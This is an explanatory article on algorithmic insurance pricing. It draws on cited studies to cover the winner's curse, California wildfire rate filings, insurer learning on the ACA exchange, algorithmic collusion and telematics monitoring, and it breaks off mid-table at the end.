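# Algorithmic pricing in insurance markets: risk prediction, reporting incentives and collusion between learning algorithms

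## Insurers, policyholders and what each can see

Algorithmic pricing in insurance is the use of computer models, trained on past data, to set each customer's premium, the price of a policy. Insurers have always had to predict what a policy will cost them, because they set the premium before the accidents, thefts and illnesses it covers have happened. They now also use such models to predict which customers will accept a given price and which claims need further checking. Customers respond by shopping around, taking more or less care, and choosing which losses to report. Rival insurers respond by changing their own prices.

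The headline figures are an imprecise guide to how far the practice has spread. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reports that about 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers use AI or plan to. But Hilton, in *NAIC survey*, notes that the 88% includes companies that only plan to explore the technology, and that a minority of car insurers use it for rating (setting premiums). For home insurers, InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC* report gives 54% for claims, 42% for fraud detection and 35% for rating. The home insurance survey also undercounts, because the NAIC (2023) limited it to "more advanced" models, which leaves out simpler predictive formulas.

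### The order of moves

A customer provides details such as age, address, car and past claims, and insurers use them to calculate quotes. In the UK much of this happens on price comparison websites, which show a customer quotes from many insurers side by side. Households found more than 60% of new home policies on these sites, according to the CMA's *ComparetheMarket home insurance deals could deny people better prices*, a notice from the UK competition regulator's case against one such site.

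The customer then chooses, seeing every premium on the page but not how the insurers set them. Each insurer knows its own quote and whether it won the sale, which it usually did not. Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues (2023), two of whom worked at the UK insurer esure, report in *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning* that customers may accept fewer than 2% of quotes even for a successful product.

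The customer may also know things about her own risk that no form asks for. Adverse selection happens when a price or contract attracts customers who cost more than the insurer's information suggests. Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra (2023), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance*, note that high-risk people have no incentive to reveal their risk. They cite George Akerlof's 1970 example of medical insurance for people over 65, in which the average health of applicants worsens as the price rises, and insurers may end up selling no policies at any price.

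Moral hazard means that being insured changes what people claim or how carefully they behave, which affects how often losses occur. Mourdoukoutas, Boonen and colleagues state in *Optimal Premium Pricing in a Competitive Stochastic Insurance Market with Incomplete Information* that an insurer cannot monitor how much of a reported loss comes from the policyholder's own conduct. Claims records alone rarely separate moral hazard from adverse selection, which concerns who buys insurance. If drivers with fuller cover claim more often, they may have been riskier from the start, or they may have grown careless once covered.

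An insurer learns of a loss only if the customer reports it. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) followed more than a million customers of a large US car insurer between 2012 and 2016. A recent claim there raised the renewal premium by 10% to 50%. It also went into databases shared across the industry, where rival insurers could see it, so a driver with a small dent had a reason to pay for the repair herself. Jin and Vasserman limited their analysis to liability claims, which involve a second party, partly because reporting a single-car accident is almost entirely up to the driver. Even reported claims give insurers little information, since the average customer filed a liability claim only about once in ten years.

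The insurer then pays the claim or investigates it first. The claimant knows what happened, but the insurer has only the paperwork unless it investigates. The insurer then sets the next premium. Basing premiums on past reported claims is called experience rating, which some insurers run as a bonus-malus system of classes with lower and higher premiums. The customer renews or leaves, and the sequence starts again. In Jin and Vasserman's data, between 5% and 20% of customers left after each six-month period.

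### From expected loss to final price

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim times its average size. A driver with a 10% yearly chance of a £3,000 claim has an expected loss of £300. If expenses and the cost of the capital the insurer must hold add £100, the technical price is £400. This is what the policy costs to provide, before any adjustment for demand or competition.

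A risk model supplies the £300. In the usual US version, as Jin and Vasserman summarise it, the insurer multiplies a base rate by factors for the driver, the vehicle, the location, the claim and credit record and the level of cover, then adds a loading for overheads and markup. The model learns these factors from past claims, and there can be many of them. The Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition authority, counted about 30 risk factors for motor insurance in its *Decision to accept binding commitments to modify a data exchange tool* (2011). One of those, the postcode, covered more than 10,500 areas. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, found in *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) that firms used anywhere from under 50 to over 400 factors in their pricing.

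Only one firm in the Financial Conduct Authority's sample added a uniform margin to the technical price across all its business. Most of the others used demand models, which predict whether a customer will buy or renew at a given premium. Some inputs to these models had little obvious connection with risk, such as the customer's browser type, the time of day of the purchase, and where the customer shops.

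Treetanthiploet and colleagues give a formula, drawn from esure's data, for the chance that a quote leads to a sale. The chance depends mainly on how far the quote lies below the average of the five best quotes, relative to the gap between that average and the average of the next five. If the five best average £500 and the next five £550, a quote of £500 or more has no chance of a sale, a quote of £450 has a chance of about 4.7%, and a quote of £300 about 15%. The insurer multiplies this chance by its margin to get its average profit per quote. If the policy costs the insurer £400, that profit is £1.56 for a quote of £480, £2.34 for £450 and £1.44 for £420, so the best price is close to £450. If the rivals' averages had been £600 and £660, the same driver, at the same risk, would have received a higher quote.

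The risk model and the demand model both learn from data, but the step that combines them has mostly been ordinary optimisation. In 2023, Treetanthiploet and colleagues described the industry standard as models trained on historical records that feed an online optimiser. They proposed using reinforcement learning instead, in which an algorithm improves its prices by trial and reward. In their tests, it earned more than every alternative except one with perfect knowledge of the market. Because the tests used synthetic data in a simulated market, they are evidence that at least one insurer was interested in such a system, but not that any insurer was using one to set live premiums.

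The law restricts how much demand may influence the price. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority found that UK insurers often sold to new customers at a discount, sometimes below cost, and then raised the premium at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. It later brought in rules against this and assessed them in *An evaluation of our GIPP remedies* (2025), where GIPP means general insurance pricing practices. In its *Roadmap for retail insurance*, the regulator concluded that loyal customers no longer face the same penalty for renewing. US regulators generally do not allow insurers to adjust prices across customer groups for reasons other than risk, and Jin and Vasserman count 15 states that explicitly outlaw this practice.

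### What rivals can see of each other

An insurer quoting on a UK comparison site does not know its rivals' prices. It receives market prices weeks later and only in aggregate, for instance as the averages in the formula above. Treetanthiploet and colleagues explain the delay as a guard against anti-competitive behaviour. Insurers commonly make several targeted price changes a week, so the market changes before the data arrive.

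UK motor insurers that subscribed to WhatIf? Private Motor, a product from the data company Experian, could once look up rivals' premiums in the broker market for almost any customer profile, two to three weeks before those prices took effect. An insurer could submit a huge batch of profiles, changing one detail at a time, and so reconstruct a rival's whole rating model. The Office of Fair Trading worried that this would help insurers coordinate. In 2011 it accepted commitments from six insurers and two software firms and closed the case without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. According to its *Private motor insurance* case page, insurers could share price data less than six months old only if the data were anonymous, combined across at least five insurers, and limited to prices already in force.

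American insurers work under nearly the opposite conditions, because they must publish filings that detail their pricing rules. Jin and Vasserman used commercial software built on those filings to calculate what each customer would have paid at the insurer's top five competitors, generating more than 50 million quotes. In one state, the average six-month quote for $50,000 of liability cover ranged from $279 at the cheapest of the six insurers to $568 at the most expensive. Differences that large can persist because customers do not pursue lower prices. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer gave up $284 a year by not taking a better offer elsewhere.

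Public access to rate filings has limits that vary by state. The Texas Insurance Code's *Public Information* section makes each filing and its supporting information public, subject to exceptions in the state's general disclosure law. Maryland's statute, which CounselStack reproduces, opens filings to inspection but lets an insurer protect a rating model's formulas, algorithms and weights as trade secrets. Filed prices also change slowly. *U.S. Rate Filings 101*, a primer from the software vendor Guidewire, puts the gap between the claims data and the period the new rates must cover at 12 to 18 months, before any regulatory review.

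A US insurer can often read its rivals' pricing rules in detail but cannot change its own quickly, while a UK insurer can reprice within days but has only a rough idea of its rivals' rules. In both countries, the data an insurer collects from devices that track driving stay private to it, and no insurer can observe how much risk its rivals are willing to bear. Mourdoukoutas and colleagues model premium competition in which each insurer knows its own attitude to risk but has only beliefs about its rivals'.

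### A high premium or a low one

Take two insurers, A and B, and a group of 1,000 drivers who must buy cover from one of them. The technical price is £400 for both. Each can charge £500 or £480. If they charge the same, they split the group evenly. If one is cheaper, it gets 900 drivers and the other keeps the 100 who never shop around. The yearly profits are:

| | B charges £500 | B charges £480 |
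| --- | --- | --- |
| **A charges £500** | A £50,000, B £50,000 | A £10,000, B £72,000 |
| **A charges £480** | A £72,000, B £10,000 | A £40,000, B £40,000 |

A earns more this year by charging £480, whatever B charges, and the same holds for B. If both charge £480, neither gains from a one-time change to its own price, so £480 is the competitive price, or Nash price. The monopoly price, here £500, maximises their joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is supra-competitive, whatever the reason for it.

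The competitive price in the example is still £80 above cost. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that competition pushes the price down to cost only when sellers have equal costs and customers regard their products as identical. Because some drivers don't switch, each insurer can charge more than cost, so a healthy margin does not prove collusion. In insurance, the £400 cost is also a forecast, so an outsider who sees a £500 premium cannot tell from the premium alone whether the insurer is taking a high margin or expects more accidents.

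Under explicit collusion, A and B agree to charge £500. Under tacit collusion, they charge £500 without any agreement because each expects the other to punish a price cut. Suppose A cuts to £480 and B responds by charging £480 from the next year on. Compared with keeping its price at £500, A earns £22,000 more in the first year and £10,000 less in every later year. By the end of the third year of B's response, A is worse off than if it had never cut, so an insurer that foresees this keeps its price at £500. The threat works only if B notices the cut, so tacit collusion depends on what rivals can see and how soon.

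Bichler and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as a form of tacit collusion in which learning algorithms arrive at prices above the competitive level without anyone having programmed them to. This definition depends on the outcome, so it would include two algorithms that settled at £500 because neither had tried £480 often enough to learn its value, even though no threat of punishment kept their prices up. The narrower meaning of tacit collusion, in which expected punishment keeps prices high, is safer to keep in mind, and the distinction matters for what a regulator could do.

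### Each side's behaviour is the other side's data

A and B could read their profits off a table, but real sellers usually know little about rivals' costs or about demand at prices they have not tried. They have to learn, and a seller that charges £500 finds out only what it earned at that price. Insurers learn especially slowly because nearly all their quotes fail to produce a sale, and the cost of the policies they do sell emerges over months or years.

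An insurer's pricing partly determines the records it learns from. If insurer A quotes a group of drivers £500 and insurer B quotes £480, A insures few of them and gets little claims data on the group. The customers A does win tend to be those whose risk it underestimated, a problem known as the winner's curse. If A raises the surcharge for claiming, drivers may report fewer small accidents, and a risk model trained on the reports will then rate them as safer even though their driving has not changed. Customers also learn from renewal quotes how much a claim raises their premium, and dishonest claimants learn which false claims get paid.

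B's repricing similarly affects A's demand model, which was trained on customers comparing A's prices with B's old ones. Treetanthiploet and colleagues report that pricing rules in real data lose accuracy over time, often within weeks. Many standard learning methods have guarantees for a single learner in an unchanging environment, but here the environment consists largely of other learners. Bichler and colleagues find no comprehensive theory of when such learners settle at the competitive price, above it, or not at all. Existing work is mostly simulation, much of it with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run profit. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning to set real prices.

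## Competing on risk prediction

When one insurer improves its risk model, its rivals' average cost per customer goes up. The insurer identifies the customers who are cheap to insure and quotes them slightly less than its rivals do. The rivals are left with the more expensive customers and have to raise their prices.

### One insurer with a better model

In a simple example, 1,000 homes look identical on the application form. Half have an expected loss of $100 a year and half of $500, so the average is $300. Insurers have no expenses, and every owner must buy cover and takes the cheapest quote. If no insurer can tell the homes apart, competition brings the premium down to $300 for all of them.

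Now insurer A gets a model that identifies each home's risk, while insurer B still sees only the average. B quotes first and A responds. If B quotes $300, A quotes $299 to the safe homes and makes $199 on each. It quotes the risky homes more than $300, so they go to B, which collects $300 and pays out $500. B loses $200 on each of 500 homes, or $100,000 in total. A quote of $400 only halves the loss, because A follows with $399 for the safe homes. At any price below $500, B loses money on the risky homes, and it either loses the safe homes to A or, below $100, loses money on those too. So B quotes $500, where it breaks even on the risky homes, and A charges the safe homes $499.

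| Who can tell the homes apart | Safe home pays | Risky home pays | Insurers' yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither insurer | $300 | $300 | None |
| Only A | $499 | $500 | A earns about $200,000 |
| Both insurers | $100 | $500 | None |

Owners of safe homes pay the most when only one insurer can identify them. Insurer A's model is worth about $200,000 a year while insurer B lacks it, and nothing once B has the same one. An insurer's profit therefore depends less on its model's accuracy than on its lead over rivals' models. The same sorting can happen in car insurance when one insurer has driving data that the others lack.

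B suffers from the winner's curse, which economists know from auctions where the item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. In insurance, the size of the curse is the expected loss of the customers an insurer wins minus the expected loss of all the customers who look alike to it. For B at a quote of $300, that is $500 minus $300, or $200. Meredith Fowlie, an economist at UC Berkeley, describes the curse from the less informed insurer's point of view in LAist's *There's another reason for high home insurance rates*: "The winner's curse here is the homes I'm winning."

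Customers who don't shop around reduce the problem. If 100 of the safe homes stay with B whatever A offers, B insures those homes and 500 costly ones, and it breaks even at $433.

The winner's curse also arises among insurers whose models are equally good. Suppose a home's true expected loss is $300, and each insurer's estimate is equally likely to be $250 or $350, independently of the others. Each estimate is right on average, but if two insurers quote their own estimates, the lower quote averages $275, so the winner loses $25 on average. With ten insurers, the lowest quote is almost always $250, and the winner loses almost $50 on average. Price comparison websites make the curse worse because so many insurers quote for the same customer. To avoid these losses, each insurer has to add a margin to its estimate.

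For the same reason, the direction of an error matters as well as its size, though a standard accuracy score counts overestimates and underestimates equally. An insurer that wants a $20 margin and overestimates a home's expected loss by $100 probably misses the sale and forgoes $20. If it underestimates by $100, it probably makes the sale and loses $80.

### Wildfire pricing in California

Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change*, looked for this pattern in California home insurance. They used the public rate filings of six large insurers, which together hold 45% of the market, to calculate the premium each would charge for about 95,000 houses in areas with wildfire risk. They matched each house to its expected yearly wildfire loss, which the data company CoreLogic had estimated by simulating thousands of fire seasons. The average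 expected loss was $303, but almost 5% of the houses had one above $1,300. Zip codes explained only 46% of the variation in expected loss.

The insurers sorted these houses with very different precision. State Farm divided the state into squares one kilometre across, while others used zip codes or a risk score with a limited number of levels. The table leaves out the sixth insurer, AAA of Southern California, because Boomhower and colleagues could not reliably estimate how its prices rise with risk.

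| Insurer | Wildfire risk classes among these houses | Share of variation in expected loss that the classes capture | Extra premium per extra $1 of expected wildfire loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State Farm | 11,946 | 82% | $1.10 |
| Liberty Mutual | 393 | 47% | $2.46 |
| USAA | 323 | 43% | $2.17 |
| Allstate | 94 | 18% | $2.87 |
| Nationwide | 30 | 16% | $3.42 |

If every insurer had the same information, an extra dollar of expected loss should add between $1 and $1.18 to the premium. The 18 cents covers the capital an insurer must hold because one fire can destroy many of its houses at once. State Farm's prices fit that range, and the other four insurers charged about two to three times as much per extra dollar of expected loss. In the riskier classes, Allstate's wildfire charge was close to the 90th percentile of expected loss within the class, and Nationwide's was between the 90th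 and the 95th. Those prices make sense for an insurer that expects to win mostly the riskiest houses in each class.

Premiums alone do not show who bought from whom, and Boomhower and colleagues had no access to the insurers' customer lists, so they simulated the sales in a pricing game. Each of the other five insurers competed separately against State Farm, at the premiums both had filed, and each household took the cheaper offer. The houses split roughly evenly, but those that State Farm's rivals won had expected wildfire losses 0.33 to 0.56 log points (roughly 39% to 75%) higher than houses that State Farm won and the rival had rated the same. This gap remained even though the filed premiums already included whatever margin the rivals had added to protect themselves.

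The size of the winner's curse depends on how easily people switch insurers. When Boomhower and colleagues assumed that switching costs a household $100, the curse barely changed. At $500 it fell to between 13% and 31%, and if nobody ever switches it disappears. Earlier studies they cite put average switching costs at $40 in US car insurance, plus $35 to $170 for searching, and at $300 to $600 in health insurance. Only about 8% of California homeowners drop their insurer in a typical year, although premiums for the same house differ widely. This suggests that switching costs are high and that the curse is therefore smaller among existing customers.

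The measure of true risk is also open to doubt because it comes from CoreLogic's model. If State Farm's model makes the same mistakes, State Farm looks better informed than it is. Boomhower and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated the analysis with public data from the US Forest Service, which eases this concern, but large fires are too rare to check these estimates well against actual losses.

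### Price regulation and exit

An insurer that faces the winner's curse needs to charge more, and California limits how much more it can charge. A request to raise overall rates by more than 6.9% is more likely to lead to a costly public hearing, and the 636 requests from 2008 to 2023 cluster at that figure. During the study period, insurers could use simulation models to divide the cost of wildfire between houses, but they had to justify their overall rates from past catastrophe claims.

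Boomhower and colleagues work out the consequences in a model with one large insurer that buys precise risk information and many small insurers that don't. Some numbers show how it works. Let expected losses within a risk class range evenly from zero to $1,000, let customers switch only for a saving above $100, and let the large insurer start with 20% of the market. Before anyone has the information, everyone pays $500. Afterwards:

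- The small insurers have to charge about $859 to break even.
- The large insurer charges $759 to every house with an expected loss below $709 and wins all of them.
- It charges $959 to its existing customers with expected losses between $709 and $959, and refuses the rest.

The average premium rises to about $793. The small insurers only break even, so the whole $293 increase goes to the large one, before the cost of the information.

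If a regulator holds the small insurers to $700, they lose money at every price they are allowed to charge, so they leave. In the model, allowing only the large insurer to raise its average price can also drive out the small ones, because the price they need to break even then goes up.

This argument predicts that insurers will exit, and some of what happened in California is consistent with that. In 2021 Allstate and Nationwide refused new policies to most houses with a CoreLogic risk score above 30 out of 100, while State Farm accepted far more of them. The FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, had 2.5% of the market statewide and 20.4% in the riskiest fifth of zip codes. However, by 2025 State Farm, the best-informed of the six insurers, had also begun to limit new policies. The winner's curse does not explain its retreat, and Boomhower and colleagues also point to rising liability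 claims and building costs.

They suggest that the state help all insurers get good risk information, which in their model usually lowers the average premium and keeps small insurers in the market. Some owners would still pay more. In the example of the 1,000 homes, owners of risky homes pay $300 when no insurer can identify those homes and $500 when every insurer can. A later study of wildfire risk, Boomhower and Fowlie's *The Efficiency and Equity Impacts of Risk Classification in Catastrophe Insurance* (2025), found that finer pricing substantially raises costs for the riskiest properties. Finer pricing also leads more owners to take worthwhile precautions, but it shifts costs onto poorer households, which tend to be in areas with higher wildfire risk.

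### When a low quote is news about the customer

In the models discussed so far, one insurer knows more than the other. *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss* (Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi, 2025) studies two insurers that are equally good at predicting risk but may reach different conclusions about the same customer. Each receives a private signal that the customer's risk is high or low, and the signal is right more often than not. The customer knows less than either insurer, so she may learn about her own risk from their offers. Abrardi and colleagues find that at least one insurer makes a profit in every equilibrium, even when the signals are almost perfect.

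In one type of equilibrium, both insurers make the same offer whatever their signals were. Suppose a customer could lose $10,000, and her chance of losing it is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. She initially puts the chance at 10% and, if she is fairly cautious, would pay up to $1,586 for full cover. Each insurer's signal is right nine times in ten, so an insurer with a low-risk signal puts the chance at 6% and the expected loss at $600. Both insurers charge $1,550. The insurer with the low-risk signal expects to make $950 if it gets the customer, which happens half the time, so it earns $475 on average.

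If the insurer cut its price to $1,500, the customer could take the cut as a sign that it has good news about her risk. She would then put her risk at 6% and pay no more than $981, so she would go without insurance rather than pay $1,500. To win her for certain, the insurer would have to charge about $980. It would then make $380, which is less than it earns by keeping its price unchanged, so prices stay high although neither insurer threatens the other.

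The insurers' offers can also differ and reveal their signals. If both signals are good, competition removes the profit, but the customer gets only partial cover, because insurers have to limit the cheap policy so that customers with less favourable signals don't choose it. If the signals conflict, the insurer with the good one makes a profit.

More precise risk signals raise the highest profit that an insurer with a low-risk signal can earn when offers hide the signals, but reduce it when offers reveal them.

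These results are theoretical and rest on demanding assumptions. Equilibria of these kinds exist only when customers are cautious enough but not too cautious, and when a customer draws optimistic conclusions from an unexpected offer. In the version with identical offers, the customer's option to go uninsured stops an insurer from cutting its price. A driver who must have cover would take the cheaper quote, so the argument fits optional insurance better than compulsory car insurance.

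### Learning what customers cost

In the models above, insurers already know how risk is distributed and how customers behave, but in a new market they have to learn this. *Firm Learning in a Selection Market* (Lucarelli and Saltzman, 2024) studies the health insurance exchange that California opened in 2014 under the Affordable Care Act, where most customers receive a government subsidy. Insurers there could not use a person's health or sex to set premiums. They could charge a 64-year-old at most three times as much as a 21-year-old, although the older customer costs them about four times as much if both are women and six times as much if both are men.

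Insurers did not know who would sign up, and many likely customers had never had insurance. Blue Shield, for example, assumed that uninsured people were as healthy as its existing customers of the same age. Insurers had to state their cost forecasts in public filings, so Lucarelli and Saltzman could compare the forecasts with actual costs. In the first year, Blue Shield's forecast of the average monthly cost per customer was $96 too high, Kaiser's was $115 too high, and Health Net's was $118 too low. By 2018, the forecasts of Blue Shield and Anthem, another large insurer, were within $5 of the actual cost.

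Their model of this learning works in yearly steps:

1. At the start of each year, insurers estimate how strongly customers respond to price, how reluctant they are to switch, and how claims depend on who enrols, using only data from earlier years.
2. Each insurer sets the premiums that maximise its expected profit under those estimates, given its rivals' premiums.
3. Customers choose plans, costs come in, and the insurers estimate everything again with another year of data.

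Economists usually assume instead that insurers knew all these quantities from the start. Lucarelli and Saltzman tested both models against the cost forecasts in the filings, which they had not used to fit either model. The learning model accounted for 40% of the variation in the forecasts and the full-knowledge model for 18%. Most of the improvement came from letting insurers learn how costs depend on who enrols. One of the six measures of fit, the one that penalises complexity most heavily, still favoured the full-knowledge model.

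They then calculated what the insurers would have charged with full knowledge. Average premiums before subsidies would have been 6.9% higher in 2016, 3.4% higher in 2017 and 0.1% higher in 2018. So these insurers, learning in a real market, priced too low. They overestimated how sensitive customers were to price and how often people switch, and they underestimated the cost of covering adults under 45. Each mistake pushes premiums down. With full knowledge, the insurers would have earned $347 more per person in 2016, and the government would have spent $274 more, because subsidies rise with premiums.

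"Too low" here means below the most profitable price. The calculation starts in 2016, so it leaves out the first year, when Blue Shield and Kaiser had overestimated their costs. The model also assumes that insurers look only one year ahead. An insurer might set a low price early on to attract customers who will rarely leave later, and the model would count that as a mistake. Lucarelli and Saltzman doubt that the insurers were doing this, because the forecast errors of all four large insurers changed direction over the five years. These insurers set premiums once a year and submitted them for review, so their record is weak evidence about algorithms that change prices every day.

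Lucarelli and Saltzman also simulated different limits on price differences, using what insurers knew in 2016. With a single premium for everyone, average premiums would have been 4.9% higher and average claims 9.9% higher, because younger, lower-cost customers drop out. With free pricing by age and sex, premiums would have been 3.8% lower. They conclude that insurers react more strongly to the information they may use when the law bans the rest, so what insurers don't know matters more under strict rules. Their enrolment figures support this, since full knowledge changes enrolment by 1.2% under a single premium and by 0.4% under the actual rules. The premium figures fit the conclusion less well. Full knowledge raises premiums by 3.2% under a single premium, 2.7% under free pricing and 6.9% under the actual rules.

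### Learning from quotes that rarely become sales

Few quotes on a price comparison website become sales, so each one gives the insurer very little information. If customers accept 2% of quotes, 1,000 quotes bring in 20 customers. An insurer needs about 80,000 quotes at each price to detect reliably that a price cut has raised the acceptance rate from 2.0% to 2.2%. It learns about risk even more slowly. If one customer in ten makes a claim within a year, those 20 customers produce two claims.

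A reinforcement learning algorithm that experimented on live customers could therefore set very bad prices for a long time before it improved. Treetanthiploet and colleagues avoid this by training their algorithm on a simulated market. They first use old quotes from a relatively long period to estimate the chance that a customer accepts a price, given the level of market prices. They expect this relationship to stay fairly stable even when market prices move. They then draw customers and market prices from recent data, let the algorithm quote, and reward each quote with the estimated chance of a sale times the estimated profit. This gives the algorithm a useful signal from every quote, compared with about two in a hundred if it learned from live sales.

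The insurer supplies the profit estimate using its own risk model, without accounting for the winner's curse. Suppose it estimates a driver's expected loss at £300 while most rivals quote as if it were £450. The rivals may have information the insurer lacks, but in this set-up their high prices raise the estimated chance of a sale without changing the estimated profit on it. An insurer could correct for this by checking whether customers it won with quotes far below the market had higher claims costs than predicted, and adding the difference to its loss estimates. It would need many claims, and could compare its quotes only with delayed market averages.

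The algorithm also treats customers as independent draws from a fixed market, so it ignores how rivals may respond to its prices. This is a strong simplification in a market where everyone reprices weekly. Because of it, this design cannot learn to keep its price high to avoid a reaction from rivals.

### When rivals share a risk model

Insurers can now get much of their risk prediction from outside the company. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) reviews foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied datasets and users then adapt to particular tasks. Language models can turn a claim note into numbers that a pricing model can use, and vision models can do the same for a photograph of a roof. In one study the paper describes, using a language model to convert ordinary policyholder details into such numbers improved the predictions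 of a standard claims model, especially when that model had few claims to learn from. Another study used street-view images to improve predictions of water damage claims. On ordinary tables of data, recent insurance comparisons have found no consistent advantage for foundation models over the decision-tree methods that insurers already use.

Small insurers stand to gain most from a method that needs few claims. If they could buy a good model cheaply, they would be less exposed to the winner's curse, and customers might pay prices closer to those in the bottom row of the first table above than to those in the middle row. But as Blier-Wong notes, insurers that reuse the same models come to depend on the same predictions and providers.

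In the earlier example, a home has a true expected loss of $300. If ten insurers use independent models, each equally likely to estimate $250 or $350, the cheapest quote is almost always $250. If all ten use one model with the same odds, they all quote $250 or all quote $350. The cheapest quote is then correct on average, and no insurer loses money by quoting less than the others. But the owner of an overestimated home can't find a lower quote elsewhere. The chance that all ten insurers overestimate her risk is one in two with a shared model, compared with about one in a thousand with independent models.

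The danger for insurers is an error that runs in the same direction across many customers. If a shared model underestimates flood damage in a whole region, competition pushes every premium down towards the same underestimate, and all the insurers lose money in the same flood. Sharing a model also removes a warning sign, because an insurer with its own model can notice that it is quoting far below the market and look for the reason.

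Insurers that share a risk model can still charge different prices. Allstate and Nationwide both used CoreLogic's wildfire scores in California. For each extra dollar of expected wildfire loss, Allstate added $2.87 to the premium and Nationwide $3.42.

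## Monitoring and how carefully people behave

The examples of competition on risk prediction treated each customer's expected loss as fixed, but customers can affect it. A driver can slow down, for example, and a homeowner can replace a wooden fence. If customers know that their premiums depend on such behaviour, they may change it, which would change the losses the insurer is trying to predict.

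### When care pays

A customer takes more care until the next bit of care costs her as much as it saves her. She chooses the level of care *e* at which

C′(e) = −p′(e) × (D + S) − s′(e) × R

C′(e) is the cost of a little more care, including time and inconvenience as well as money. p is the chance of an accident, and −p′(e) is how much a little more care lowers it. D is the part of the loss she pays herself, and S is the extra premium she would pay in later years after a claim. s is her risk score, −s′(e) is how many penalty points a little more care removes, and R is how much each point adds to her future premiums.

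Suppose an accident costs $3,000, of which the driver pays $500, and a claim adds $600 to her later premiums. Each step of extra care lowers her yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. The first step costs her $8 a year in time and effort, the second $20 and the third $40. An accident costs her $1,100 in total, so each step saves her an average of $11 a year, and she takes only the first. The second step would prevent an average of $30 of losses for $20, but most of the savings would go to the insurer. If each step also improves her driving score enough to cut her premiums by $15 a year, each is worth $26 to her, so she takes the first two.

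A model that scores her on her age and zip code may predict her accidents well, but driving more carefully doesn't change her age or zip code, so s′(e) is zero and she stops after the first step. A score can also reward care too much. If the discount were $35 a step, she would also take the third step, spending $40 to prevent $30 of losses.

### A monitoring programme at a US car insurer

Jin and Vasserman studied a US car insurer's programme that let new customers share their driving data. Customers decided whether to take part before seeing any prices. The insurer then posted participants a device that plugged into the car, recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and beeped when they did something that counted against them. They had until the end of the fifth month to complete 100 to 150 days of driving with it. They received an immediate discount averaging 4.6%,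 and a discount or surcharge at renewal that depended on their score. The renewal discount averaged 7% and continued after the device was removed.

Drivers who completed the programme had fewer claims than others. Safer drivers may have been more likely to sign up, or the device may have made drivers more careful. Jin and Vasserman could separate these explanations because the monitoring was temporary. The table shows their estimates before adjustment for differences between drivers.

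| Liability claims per 100 drivers in six months | First six months | Following year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers who completed monitoring | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Other drivers | 4.5 | 4.4 |

After the monitored drivers removed the device, their claims rose by 0.7 per 100 drivers, while claims in the unmonitored group fell by 0.1. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the device explains the difference of 0.8. After adjusting for the drivers' characteristics and cover, Jin and Vasserman estimate the effect at 0.9 claims, or 23%. The device was in the car for only 142 days on average, and scaling the effect up to a full six months gives 29.5%, which is the basis for their statement that drivers were 30% safer while monitored.

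The adjusted gap between the two groups in the first six months was 1.4 claims per 100 drivers. Changed behaviour accounts for 0.9 of this, or 64%. The rest is selection, since the drivers with the device were safer than the others even without it.

The method works only if the two groups have the same underlying trend. Jin and Vasserman checked this by repeating the comparison over later periods, when nobody had a device, and found no difference. They also checked whether drivers quit after an accident, which would make those who finished look safer. About 27% of those who started quit, but of more than 10,000 claims by monitored customers, only 13 came within a week of the customer quitting.

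The 30% figure applies to people who chose to take part. Jin and Vasserman expect a smaller effect among drivers in general, because those who refuse may be less able to change how they drive. Jin and Vasserman also cannot separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that someone is watching.

### Driving for the score

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, studied the driving itself, using records on more than 100,000 people who had asked a major US car insurer for a quote between March 2012 and November 2014, with daily sensor readings for those who accepted monitoring. After six months, the monitored drivers braked hard 21% less often, but the distance they drove had not changed significantly. Under the care formula, a likely reason is that braking earlier takes only a few seconds, while cutting mileage means giving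 up journeys.

Drivers improved more in states with no-fault insurance, where premiums are typically higher and a percentage discount is therefore worth more money. Everyone in the programme received the same feedback, so Soleymanian and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the money mattered too. These states may differ from the others in more than their premiums, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

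They conclude that participants become better drivers, but their sensor data end when the device is removed after six months. Jin and Vasserman's claims data continue after monitoring ends and show claims rising again. Once the insurer has fixed the score, the driver's discount no longer depends on how she drives. An insurer could leave the device in for longer, but Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need to gain $93 before accepting even temporary monitoring. Monitoring also costs the insurer about $35 per driver.

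A driver can also improve her score without becoming safer. Keeping more distance from the car in front reduces both hard braking and accidents, but driving through a light that is turning red to avoid braking hard improves her score while raising her risk. Both changes reduce hard braking, so claims data are needed to tell them apart. Claims fell in the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, which suggests that drivers mostly changed in ways that made them safer.

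The insurer in that programme told drivers which behaviours affected the discount but not by how much. This makes the score harder to game, but it also weakens the incentive to drive carefully, because a driver who doesn't know how much a hard brake will cost her can't tell how much care is worth taking.

### Who gets to see the score

A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the six months after monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme was worth $11.60 a year to the average customer and $7.90 to the insurer. Rivals, who could not see the score, lost an estimated $6.20 because the insurer could identify safe drivers and offer them lower prices. The net gain of $13.30 would have been $4.80 if monitoring had not changed how people drove.

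They then simulate a law that makes the insurer share its scores with rivals. Suppose the score shows that a driver is 30% safer than the insurer had thought. While the score is private, the insurer can offer her a 10% discount and she will probably stay, because rivals still quote her as an average driver. Its later profit on her pays for the discount that persuaded her to join. If rivals can see the score, they will compete for her, the later profit shrinks, and the insurer has less reason to pay people to join. In the simulation, the insurer cuts the joining discount and fewer drivers take part.

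| | Prices the insurer actually charged | Most profitable prices, scores private | Scores shared with rivals |
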